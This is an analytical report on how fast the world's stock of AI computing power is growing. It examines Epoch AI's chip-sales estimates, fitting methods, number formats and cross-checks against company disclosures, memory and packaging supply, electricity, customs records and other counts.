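Suppose the world has no AI chips before 2022. It adds 1 unit of computing power that year, 6 in 2023 and 15 in 2024, and additions keep growing 2.5× a year after that.

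| Year | Additions | Growth of additions | Stock | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 2026 | 93.75 | 2.5× | 153.25 | 2.6× |

A log-linear fit to the additions from 2022 to 2025 gives 3.25× a year, although additions never grew at that rate. Including 2026 lowers the fit to about 3.0× because the jump in 2023 has less weight in a longer series, not because growth slowed in 2026. A fit that starts in 2023 gives 2.5× with or without 2026.

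The stock follows a different path, because

growth of stock = 1 + additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year

The stock's growth factor in 2024 is 1 + 15 ÷ 7, or 3.1×. If additions keep growing at a constant rate, the stock's growth gradually approaches that rate, which it can do from above or below. If the world had owned 5 units before 2022 and additions had been the same, the stock would have gone from 6 to 12, 27 and 64.5. Its growth would then have risen from 2× to 2.25× and 2.4×, instead of falling from 7× to 3.1× and 2.7×.

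### The same jump in the real data

The real additions follow a similar pattern. The chip-by-chip table that Epoch AI published in January adds up to 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a growth factor of 5.9×. Growth slowed after that. Fitting lines to different parts of the table gives these results:

| Quarters in the fit | Makers | Growth factor per year |
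|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | All | 3.9× |
| Q1 2022 to Q4 2025, the last one unfinished | All | 3.4× |
| Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | Nvidia only | 3.3× |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | All | 2.7× |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | Nvidia only | 2.7× |

The January data therefore already showed growth of only 2.7× a year since the start of 2024. Most of the drop from 3.3× to 2.5× comes from the later starting date, and the rest comes from newer sales and revisions to the data.

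The growth factor also depends on which makers are counted. Figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start in the first quarter of 2024, when the table's total grows 1.7×, compared with 1.3× for Nvidia and Google alone. Epoch AI says these three makers accounted for less than 10% of production then and probably had a minimal effect on the growth rate, but in the table they make up 25%. Epoch AI has since cut its Amazon figures, but even without Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for 13%. Nvidia is the only maker with data for the whole period, so its 3.3× is the most consistent long-run figure.

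The January trend for all makers is also 3.3×, but this may be a coincidence. The table has only 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the unfinished last quarter of 2025, about a third of the later estimate. Including that quarter lowers the fit from 3.9× to 3.4× and widens the 90% interval from 3.6–4.2× to 2.9–4.0×, which is closer to the published 2.7–4.1×. Epoch AI may therefore have included an unfinished quarter, which would have roughly offset the effect of the late arrivals.

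It is hard to be sure what explains the gap, because the trend predates the table. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarised the trend on 18 January, ten days before Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates. But the revision is too small to explain the gap. Subtracting all of it from the last four finished quarters would lower the growth factor only from 3.9× to about 3.8×.

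The October trend starts after the jump, so it is a better guide to recent growth, but it covers less than three years. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth slowed further within that period, though the slowdown wasn't statistically significant. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Computing power per dollar rises quickly when a new generation takes over, so a trend that ends just before a changeover tends to understate growth.

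### Spending and better chips

Additions can grow because customers spend more or because each dollar buys more computing power:

growth of additions = growth of spending × growth of computing power per dollar

Epoch AI has estimated both for each quarter from 2023 to 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. For this purpose it measures computing power in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. Adding up the quarters gives:

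| | Spending | Computing power per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

The 3.1× for spending is somewhat too high, because about a ninth of the 2024 spending went to makers that the database doesn't cover in 2023. Even so, most of the growth in 2024 came from higher spending, while most of it in 2025 came from better chips. Computing power per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced Hopper. A single line fitted to all twelve quarters gives 49% a year, which is too high for the first period and too low for the second.

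What drives growth has therefore changed since 2024, even though the growth factor has held steady at 2.5×. If spending keeps growing 1.6× a year but growth in computing power per dollar returns to 6% a year between generations, additions will grow only 1.7× a year until the next generation arrives.

### Why the stock grew faster than additions in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, 13.3 million of them new. If additions grow 2.5× in 2026, the world will add 33 million more and the stock will reach 53 million, growth of 2.7×. Installed compute would still be growing slightly faster than additions, as in the invented example.

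For earlier years, the stock's growth depends heavily on chips that the database leaves out. The database's running total starts from zero in early 2022 and rises 5.6× during 2023. Epoch AI's older Nvidia series, which combines revenue with a list of clusters, puts the stock at the end of 2021 at 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 340,000 H100-equivalents. Chips delivered before the sales database begins but not yet counted in that series add perhaps 90,000 more. Including all these chips lowers growth in 2023 from 5.6× to 2.8×. By 2025 they are such a small part of the total that they lower growth only from 3.0× to 2.9×.

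The figures so far count a chip as soon as its maker sells it. If chips start working three months after they are sold, the working stock at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100-equivalents. With a six-month delay, Epoch AI puts it at 12 million. A constant delay also changes the growth factor, because the working stock reflects earlier sales, from a period when the stock sold was growing faster. In the January table, the stock sold grew 3.3× in the year to September 2025, which corresponds to a three-month delay, and 3.5× in the year to June, which corresponds to a six-month delay.

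A changing delay can matter more. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. In the extreme case where every owner went from a three-month delay to none during 2025, the working stock would have grown from 5 million to 20 million, or 4×. The number of chips in use can therefore grow much faster than the number sold for a year or so, but not for long, because the delay can't fall below zero.

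### Fitting a line to a running total

Fitting a line to the stock of installed compute can badly overstate its growth if the series starts from zero. For the January table, a fit to the running total from early 2022 to September 2025 gives growth of 5.1× a year. Adding the 430,000 H100-equivalents from before the database begins lowers this to 3.0×.

Running totals also make an estimate look more certain than it is. In the invented example, suppose someone counts an order for 5 units twice in 2024. Only that year's additions are wrong (20 instead of 15), but every stock figure from 2024 on is 5 too high (27 instead of 22, then 64.5 instead of 59.5). Standard regression assumes that each point's error is independent, so it treats these figures as separate evidence. Adding up the numbers also smooths out their ups and downs, so the points lie closer to the line and the interval shrinks.

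It is possible to work out roughly how large the effect is. If the stock grows by a factor G from one quarter to the next, then for small errors

% error in new total = (% error in last total ÷ G) + (% error in new additions × (1 − 1/G))

Growth of 2.3× a year means G = 1.23 a quarter, so each total inherits 1 ÷ 1.23, or 81%, of the previous one's percentage error. If the errors in additions are independent, the true standard error of the slope in a long series is about

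√((1 + 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81)) ≈ 3.1

times the one that standard regression reports. An interval that ignores this would be about a third as wide as it should be.

The January table shows the same effect on a smaller scale. For the seven quarters from the start of 2024, a fit to additions gives 2.7×, with a standard 90% interval of 2.5–3.0×, and a fit to the running total gives 3.5×, with an interval of 3.3–3.7×. The second interval is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale, even though both fits use the same sales. In 2015, King and colleagues made the same point about epidemics, that fitting a curve to cumulative cases instead of new ones makes the growth rate look more certain than it is.

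The older Nvidia trend of 2.3× a year is also based on a running total, but Epoch AI calculated its uncertainty interval with a bootstrap instead of the standard formula. Each resampled list produces a new series, so an error in one quarter can carry over into later quarters.

### When the surge happened

The two methods also place the surge in different years. Installed compute grew 1.7× in 2023 and 2.7× in 2024 in the older Nvidia series, but the surge came in 2023 in the sales database. Nvidia's accounts support the earlier date. Revenue from chips and servers, as compiled by Epoch AI, grew 3.4×, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year. It then grew 2.6×, to $102.3 billion.

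Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a stock with a flow. If Nvidia's sales from the database are added to the same estimate of earlier chips, its stock grew 2.6× in 2023. Three more differences account for the rest of the gap:

| Calculation for Nvidia's stock | Growth in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Sales database plus earlier chips | 2.6× |
| The same, with chips counted three months after sale | 2.2× |
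| The same, starting from the older series' level for the end of 2022 | 1.8× |
| The older series as published | 1.7× |

The delay matters because sales were rising quickly. Counting chips three months after sale moves the 450,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2023 into 2024, and moves only 77,000 from the last quarter of 2022 into 2023.

The older series starts too high because it counts too many A100s. It has 860,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022, while the sales database gives about 620,000 with the same delay. With a larger starting stock, the same additions produce a smaller growth factor. The small remaining gap probably comes from chips that the older series removes as failed and from H100 clusters that owners announced late.

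When the database uses the same delay, the two methods agree well for 2024, with each adding about 2.5 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips. Nvidia sold about 450,000 of these in 2023 and the rest in the first nine months of 2024. Its sales grew fastest in 2023, but from a low level. Sales grew more slowly in 2024, but the compute added that year exceeded the total installed at the start of the year, so installed compute grew fastest then.

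### The number format

Changing the number format doesn't affect a growth factor if it changes every chip's speed by the same multiple. For this reason, Epoch AI says its choice of 8-bit speeds rarely matters. But the format matters when new chips support a shorter format that older chips lack, or when designers speed up one format more than the others.

Pilz and colleagues' cluster list shows the first effect. Computing power in leading company clusters grows 2.7× a year at 16 bits and 3.0× in each cluster's fastest format. A single move from 16 to 8 bits, which doubles speed, would be enough to explain the difference. Spread over six years, that doubling multiplies the yearly growth factor by 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, which raises 2.7 to about 3.0.

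Nvidia's B300 is an example of the second effect. It has the same rated 8-bit speed as the B200, but its 4-bit speed is 1.5 times the B200's, according to the hardware figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Measuring compute in 8-bit operations therefore shows no improvement from the B200 to the B300.

The B300 sold in such large numbers that the unit changes the growth factor for the whole world. The spending and performance figures from Epoch AI give three results for the same chips:

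| Unit | Computing power sold in 2025 ÷ sold in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 2.7× |
| Bit-operations (operations × bits) | 3.1× |
| Operations in each chip's fastest format | 4.7× |

The last figure counts Nvidia's Blackwell chips at their 4-bit speeds and all other chips at 8 bits, since the H100 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8. It ignores the 4-bit speeds of AMD's newest chips, which sold in much smaller numbers. Few users would see the full 4.7×, because AI models don't do all their arithmetic in the shortest format. For one large model, Epoch AI assumes 4-bit speeds for operations that use the model's parameters and 8-bit speeds for attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones.

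### Compute and the capacity to run AI agents

All these units measure how fast chips can do arithmetic. When a model answers a request, memory can matter just as much. The model first reads all the input tokens in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored results from the earlier text. Epoch AI approximates the time for each stage as

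time = the longer of (time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

Epoch AI applied this to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 B200s can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so one pass through the parameters takes at least 0.87 milliseconds, however fast the chips can multiply. The rack can spread this time across many users by writing one token for each of them in the same pass.

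Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, as in long tasks by AI agents. Both estimates are adjusted for the performance that testers measured on real chips. The same number of H100-equivalents can therefore differ 40-fold in output depending on the work.

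In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a new measure for this kind of work, the Inference Performance Index by Jason Li. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that by this measure the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year (doubling every 5.5 months), while 8-bit compute grew 2.6× (doubling every 8.7 months). Capacity per unit of 8-bit compute therefore rose about 1.8×. One likely reason is that racks of 72 closely linked chips replaced eight-chip servers.

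Six months earlier, Epoch AI had projected that the capacity to run a fixed model would grow 3.4× a year from 2026, the same rate as compute. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data from memory, was growing faster, at 4.1× a year, so Epoch AI expected compute to limit that capacity in the long run.

That comparison probably mixes a stock with a flow. Epoch AI describes the 4.1× as growth in the total bandwidth of all chips shipped since 2022, which suggests a fit to a running total that starts from zero. The same kind of fit gives 5.1× for compute in the January table. Chip specifications also make it unlikely that bandwidth grew faster than compute. An A100 has about 6 terabytes a second of bandwidth per H100-equivalent, compared with 3.4 for an H100 and 3.2 for a B200. Epoch AI's 90% interval for bandwidth growth, 4.0–4.5×, is based on different assumptions about which versions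 of each chip were sold, so it wouldn't reveal a mismatch between stock and flow. If the 4.1× does come from a running total, memory bandwidth has been growing more slowly than compute and could limit long agent tasks for longer than the May projection implies.

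## Checks against company disclosures, components, power and customs records

Epoch AI's count of chips sold can be compared with the shipment numbers that chipmakers have occasionally disclosed, and with outside figures for the memory, electricity and money that the counted chips would require. These comparisons test the count only if the figures could have disagreed with it, and several of them include the count or were used to estimate it.

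### Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, not counting China. Epoch AI's revenue model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period. If each Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, Nvidia's figures total 11.5 million H100-equivalents and Epoch's total 10.65 million, or 7% fewer. The disclosure rules out a large error in the total for the two generations.

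Rounding could explain the difference for Hopper but not for Blackwell. Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million dies (pieces of silicon), with two in each chip. The model implies 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million. Epoch AI hasn't settled on an explanation, but it suggests that its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, that cheaper variants may have sold better than it assumes, or that it may credit too much revenue to Hopper.

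The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than the Blackwell one because Epoch AI partly fitted its Hopper prices to this disclosure. Huang put Hopper revenue outside China at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's own split of Nvidia's revenue gives $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, a million more than Huang reported. Epoch AI doesn't describe fitting its Blackwell prices this way, and its Blackwell estimate matches the disclosure less closely.

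Nvidia's growth into 2025 was, if anything, slightly faster than the database shows. A total for a single date can't test a growth rate directly, but the split between generations gives some evidence about timing, because Nvidia sold nearly all of these Blackwell chips within the last twelve months of the period. At face value, the disclosure means that the model has 7% too many Hoppers and 15% too few Blackwells. Growth from a quarter of pure Hopper sales to a quarter of pure Blackwell sales would then be 27% higher than modelled. If rounding explains as much of the gap as it can, the correction falls to 8%. It is smaller still because real quarters contain both generations, and it would shrink further if a large share of the missing chips were weaker B100s.

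### Amazon's disclosure and the data-centre evidence

For Amazon's Trainium2, the first estimate of 2.5 million chips was 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed in February 2026. With no total from Amazon to work from, Epoch AI had started from two large sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, whose size it estimated partly from satellite images. Its later account of this evidence puts 714,000 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 at Madison, Mississippi, by the end of 2025. The total then follows from two shares:

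all Trainium2 chips = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI gives 70–85% for the first share and 60–90% for the second. The midpoints give about 1.8 million chips, and a simulation over the full ranges gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. If Amazon really had 1.4 million, the two sites held 74% of them, close to the 77% maximum the two ranges allow. So if the site counts are right, the error came mainly from overestimating how many chips Amazon had elsewhere. The site counts could also be too high. Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000 chips at New Carlisle by October, though it planned to have a million there by year-end.

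Amazon said that 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running, and it said so five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities could add an error of about 10%. It now uses Amazon's number as its estimate for the end of 2025, so the number can no longer be used to test Epoch AI's estimate. One outside forecast supports Amazon's number. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, and adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million.

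Neither Amazon's total nor this forecast checks the growth rate of Amazon's chips. That rate comes from a SemiAnalysis chart in which Trainium2 production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC cuts the dies for AI chips from silicon wafers, then joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a packaging process called CoWoS. If the chips in the sales count needed more wafers, HBM or CoWoS packaging than the world produced, the count would be too high.

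Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a comparison of this kind for the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the chip-sales model among its uses. The demand side starts from the sales count. For packaging, the calculation is

wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

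Epoch AI dates this component demand 8 to 10 weeks before the sale, because factories use the components before a finished chip ships. It also adds chips that Nvidia had made but not sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that US export restrictions blocked in April 2025 and about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year.

Epoch AI estimates component supply from separate sources. It divides TSMC's revenue from its most advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer, and takes CoWoS packaging capacity from industry reports. For high-bandwidth memory, it relies on Micron, one of the three main makers, which put the world market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

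By this calculation, the four designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 10% of its advanced wafers. Estimated use is below supply in all three cases, but the wafer comparison is a weak check because phones and other products use most of the wafers. Memory is the tightest limit, since with the same mix of chips the four designers could have made at most 11% more. Allowing for uncertainty in both demand and supply, Epoch AI estimates about a 5% chance that its 2025 demand estimate exceeds supply for memory, and a near-zero chance for packaging.

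This limit leaves room for the Blackwell chips that Nvidia reported but the model leaves out. Each chip has 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM. At about $15 per gigabyte, another 460,000 chips would need $1.3 billion to $2.0 billion of memory, less than the $3.5 billion that the four designers left unused.

An overcount is harder to detect. The 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that turned out not to exist would have needed about $1.6 billion of memory over two years at the same price. That would also have fitted within the limit, so the memory comparison would not have revealed one of the largest known errors in the database.

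Unexplained supply may have gone to other buyers, so it isn't evidence of an undercount either. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the world's HBM did not go to any of the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

Outside estimates of what each designer used are more useful, since they can show errors in both directions. This table compares numbers of CoWoS wafers:

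| Designer and year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 |

Epoch AI's and JP Morgan's figures for Nvidia and AMD differ by less than 10%. For Google, JP Morgan's numbers are higher but grow by 1.4× instead of 1.6×. They cover everything Broadcom packages, which may include chips for Meta. Another firm's estimate for 2025 is 80,000. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so it is hard to say why the two disagree. The comparison also depends on how many chips Epoch AI assumes fit on a wafer, and an error in that assumption could hide an error in the number of chips.

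### Electricity

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The calculation is

power = chips sold × rated watts per chip × 2.5

The factor of 2.5 covers servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, and comes from one type of data centre built around Blackwell racks. The chips alone account for 12 gigawatts. This figure is the chip count converted to power, so it can't confirm the count. If the count were 20% too high, the power estimate would also be 20% too high.

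Meter readings would mainly test whether Epoch AI's estimate is too low. Running every chip at full load all year would take 30 gigawatts × 8,760 hours, or about 263 terawatt-hours. If AI data centres used much more than that, Epoch AI must have missed chips or assumed too little overhead. If they used less, the count could still be right, because chips rarely draw their full rated power and some are waiting for installation.

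Electricity statistics rarely separate AI chips from other computers. The International Energy Agency publishes estimates for data centres of all kinds, including those that run websites and store files. Such a total can grow slowly even while AI's part of it grows quickly.

Surveys of individual sites come closer to an outside check. The satellite-based survey had found data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment by November 2026. It assumes that servers and networking multiply the power the chips need by 1.74. At that ratio, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 21 gigawatts. The survey has not found more equipment than the chips sold could account for, which is the only result that would contradict the sales count.

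### Spending and why it grows more slowly than computing power

Published figures on money and factory output show slower growth than the chip count:

| Measure | Period | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2024 to 2025 | 2.7× |
| World HBM market | 2024 to 2025 | 1.9× |
| CoWoS capacity | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | 1.9× |
| Google's capital spending | 2024 to 2025 | about 1.75× |
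| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Year to the quarter ending January 2026 | 1.75× |
| TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 2024 to 2025 | 1.55× |

These figures are consistent with the 2.7×, because spending is growing and each dollar also buys more computing power. At Epoch AI's prices, switching from H100s to B200s gives 1.9 times the computing power for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Nvidia shipped almost tripled in 2025, far more than its revenue grew. Power use also grows more slowly than computing power, because computing power per watt has risen about 1.4× a year at the largest data centres.

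Spending figures can therefore be used to check only one of the two factors behind growth in additions, and they confirm that spending rose by well over half in a year. The rest of the 2.7× comes from computing power per dollar, which depends on the product mix, prices and rated speeds that Epoch AI uses. A large improvement in computing power per dollar is hard to doubt, because the rated speeds are public and Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of its data-centre compute revenue by the quarter ending in April 2025. Huang's total for Blackwell is the best outside evidence of how large that improvement was.

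The TSMC figures are the least informative because AI chips used only about a tenth of these wafers. Nearly all the growth in the total could come from phone processors, which would not change the number of AI chips.

The count passes a check against capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings and equipment, because it doesn't imply that buyers spent more on chips than they spent in total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products accounted for about 30% of 2024 capital spending at Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. Growth in capital spending varied widely between buyers, so one company's accounts are a poor guide to the whole market. Oracle's spending, for example, rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, a factor of 3.2.

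Epoch AI has also used capital spending to build some of its estimates. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, which seemed implausible. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share of the revenue to about 13%. This changes the estimated split of chips between owners, but not the estimated total. For Google, capital spending affects the estimated number of chips. One of Epoch AI's methods for estimating Google's 2025 spending on TPUs was to increase the 2024 amount by 75%, in line with the growth in Google's capital spending. Any agreement between the TPU count and Google's capital spending is therefore partly a result of the method.

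### Customs records

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so export records can be used to track them without relying on chipmakers' accounts. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a database of AI chip imports based on customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the main result, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

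These results are shares of a world total, so they can't show how fast the total is growing. The United States could hold 72% of a stock that doubles every year or of one that triples. A total built from customs values would be a better test, but converting dollars into computing power would still require prices and a product mix.

Ordinary trade statistics are too broad to isolate AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the customs code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips and finds world imports of $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from chips and servers over nearly the same 12 months was $38.9 billion, so most of those imports must have been other kinds of chips.

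Waugh (2026) used a language model to identify the detailed US customs codes for goods used to build and run AI infrastructure in *Trade in AI-Related Products*. US imports of these goods grew 73% between 2023 and 2025, or 1.3× a year, while other imports grew only 3%. Epoch AI estimates that world spending on AI chips rose roughly fivefold over the same two years. The gap suggests that in 2023 AI chips were only a small part of the imports Waugh counted. Tom's Hardware's *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion* reports that US imports of all computer hardware and semiconductors rose faster, by 60% in 2025 alone, to more than $450 billion. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips also grew 60% that year, but the import total includes laptops and ordinary servers, so the match is only weak support for Epoch AI's estimate.

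Customs records can also miss chips or place them in the wrong country. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* calculates that domestic production and reported chip imports account for only half of the chips the United States uses. Many of the rest presumably arrive inside finished products. Two countries' records of the same trade may also disagree. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that in 2024–25, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

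Chip smuggling affects estimates of national shares much more than estimates of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, and its central figure of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Nvidia booked the revenue from its smuggled chips wherever they ended up, so the sales count includes them.

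### Counts by other groups

The market research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips the largest buyers acquired in 2024. Epoch AI reports Omdia's figures as 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

Omdia's numbers allow a rough check on Nvidia's total. The four buyers other than Meta bought 975,000 chips. Nvidia said that large cloud providers, probably these four, brought in 45% to 50% of its data-centre revenue. If they also bought that share of the chips, Nvidia sold about 2 million Hoppers in 2024, a quarter fewer than the 2.67 million in Epoch AI's database. Omdia may have counted too few. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia's figure for it, though it never confirmed that it did. Epoch AI uses Omdia's figures to divide Nvidia's chips between owners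 but not to set the total, so the comparison is a fair test of that total. It covers only one year, so it can't test growth.

Omdia also estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024, while the SemiAnalysis production chart implies about 500,000. Epoch AI doesn't know how Omdia divided its total between Trainium2 and the much weaker older models.

Reported purchases from the Chinese chip designer Cambricon match its accounts. Cambricon made about 25,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, and its largest customer provided 79.1% of its revenue. Industry observers think this customer was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which reportedly bought around 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of those made. Cambricon is far too small to affect the world total, and no comparable pair of figures exists for Nvidia or Google.

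SemiAnalysis publishes the most detailed outside work on chip production. Epoch AI relies on that work for the timing of Amazon's chips, most of the Huawei count and several of the Nvidia prices, so it isn't a separate check on the database as a whole.

Official bodies have done little independent counting. The US Commerce Department's low figure for 2025 covers only Huawei. A 2026 research note from the Federal Reserve charts AI computing capacity by country and describes a massive expansion in 2024, led by the United States and China. Its data tables show that the series sums the capacity of the AI supercomputers Epoch AI has recorded, so it isn't an independent count.

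## Which data and assumptions the estimates share

Many of the other published figures also use one another's data. Five sources recur: Nvidia's accounts, the cluster list by Pilz and colleagues, reports from SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI's two databases, one of chip specifications and one of training runs. Epoch AI also produced or co-produced every estimate in the table below.

"Yes" means that the source enters the calculation directly. A dash means that it isn't among the main inputs in the published method.

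| Estimate | Nvidia revenue | Cluster list | Chip specifications | SemiAnalysis | Training-run database | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's installed compute, 2.3× | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the cluster list | Through the cluster list | Epoch AI |
| Leading-cluster compute, 2.5× | – | Yes | Yes | Some clusters | Some clusters | Epoch AI and others |
| Compute additions, 3.3× and 2.5×; world's installed compute, 3× | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Epoch AI |
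| Largest data centre, 3.3× | – | – | Yes | – | – | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, 5× | – | – | Some runs | – | Yes | Epoch AI |
| Owners of the world's chips | Through chip sales | – | Through chip sales | Through chip sales | – | Epoch AI |

Only the chip specifications appear in every row. The rated speeds come from manufacturers, so another research group would probably use the same numbers. The estimates also all assume that rated speed is a good measure of computing power, which is a bigger concern. Pilz and colleagues mention two exceptions. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's rated speed, but it runs some trained models about as well because it reads memory quickly. AMD's MI300X has a higher rated speed than the H100, but SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large training runs.

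If new chips fall further short of their rated speeds than old ones did, every growth factor in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents is too high, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the error. Estimates of training compute avoid this error when researchers calculate them from a model's parameters and tokens, which doesn't require the chips' rated speed.

The estimates rely less on SemiAnalysis than its place in the table suggests. The chip-sales database depends on it most for Amazon's and Huawei's chips, which made up about 8% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. For Nvidia's prices, Epoch AI also has other analysts' reports and Nvidia's statements.

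The same people work on several of the estimates, and the effect of this overlap is harder to assess. Josh You, for example, co-wrote the first description of the chip-sales method, Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of growth in additions and its November estimate of TPU shipments. Colleagues tend to make similar choices where the evidence is thin, and they may check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. There is no direct evidence that these habits have biased the growth factors, and Epoch AI has published large corrections to its own figures.

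### From the cluster list to Nvidia's installed compute

The growth factors of 2.3× for Nvidia's installed compute and 2.5× for leading clusters are similar, but the two estimates are only partly independent. Both start in 2019, use 16-bit speeds and rely on the same list of clusters. For the Nvidia estimate, though, Epoch AI takes only the mix of chips from that list and gets total spending from Nvidia's accounts.

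If researchers discovered several huge clusters from 2024 with the same mix of chips as the clusters already on the list, the 2.5× estimate would rise, because the largest machines at the end of the period would be larger than previously thought. The 2.3× estimate wouldn't change, because total spending and the chip mix would stay the same.

The start of the period is a more serious problem for the cluster trend. Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the early machines above the trend, such as Summit, were the largest in the world or whether their data is missing others. If companies had large secret clusters in 2019, the trend line starts too low and is too steep. Secret clusters would make the estimate for Nvidia's chips wrong only if those clusters contained different chips from the known ones.

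### How the researchers estimate the list's coverage

To work out what share of the world's clusters they had found, Pilz and colleagues compared their list with a world total based on press and analyst reports. Using the estimate of Nvidia's installed compute instead would have been circular, since that estimate relies partly on their list.

These reports gave about 500,000 H100 and H200 chips in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. Another report put production at up to 1.5 million in the last quarter of 2024, so the researchers also considered an average of 1 million a quarter that year. This gave a range of 2.5 million to 4.5 million chips for the two years together. The range looks reasonable, because the later chip-sales database counts 3.0 million by the end of September 2024, including the Chinese version, the H800.

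The figure for Google's TPUs is much weaker. According to one report, Google probably made 2 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues assumed a similar number for 2024, for a total of at least 4 million. That is a large part of their world total of 9.6 million to 13.1 million chips of all kinds. Their list includes 1.2 million chips, or 9–13% of the world total. Leaving TPUs out of both the list and the total raises the coverage to 13–20%.

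The researchers also estimated coverage for each company, but these estimates aren't a separate check. For Microsoft, they multiplied its estimated 19% share of Nvidia's revenue by the same range for H100s to get 475,000 to 855,000 chips. Their figures for Google and Amazon, 170,000 and 200,000 H100s in 2024, match Omdia's estimates after rounding and probably come from Omdia. The comparison with IDC's total for China is more independent, because IDC made its own estimate of the country's computing power.

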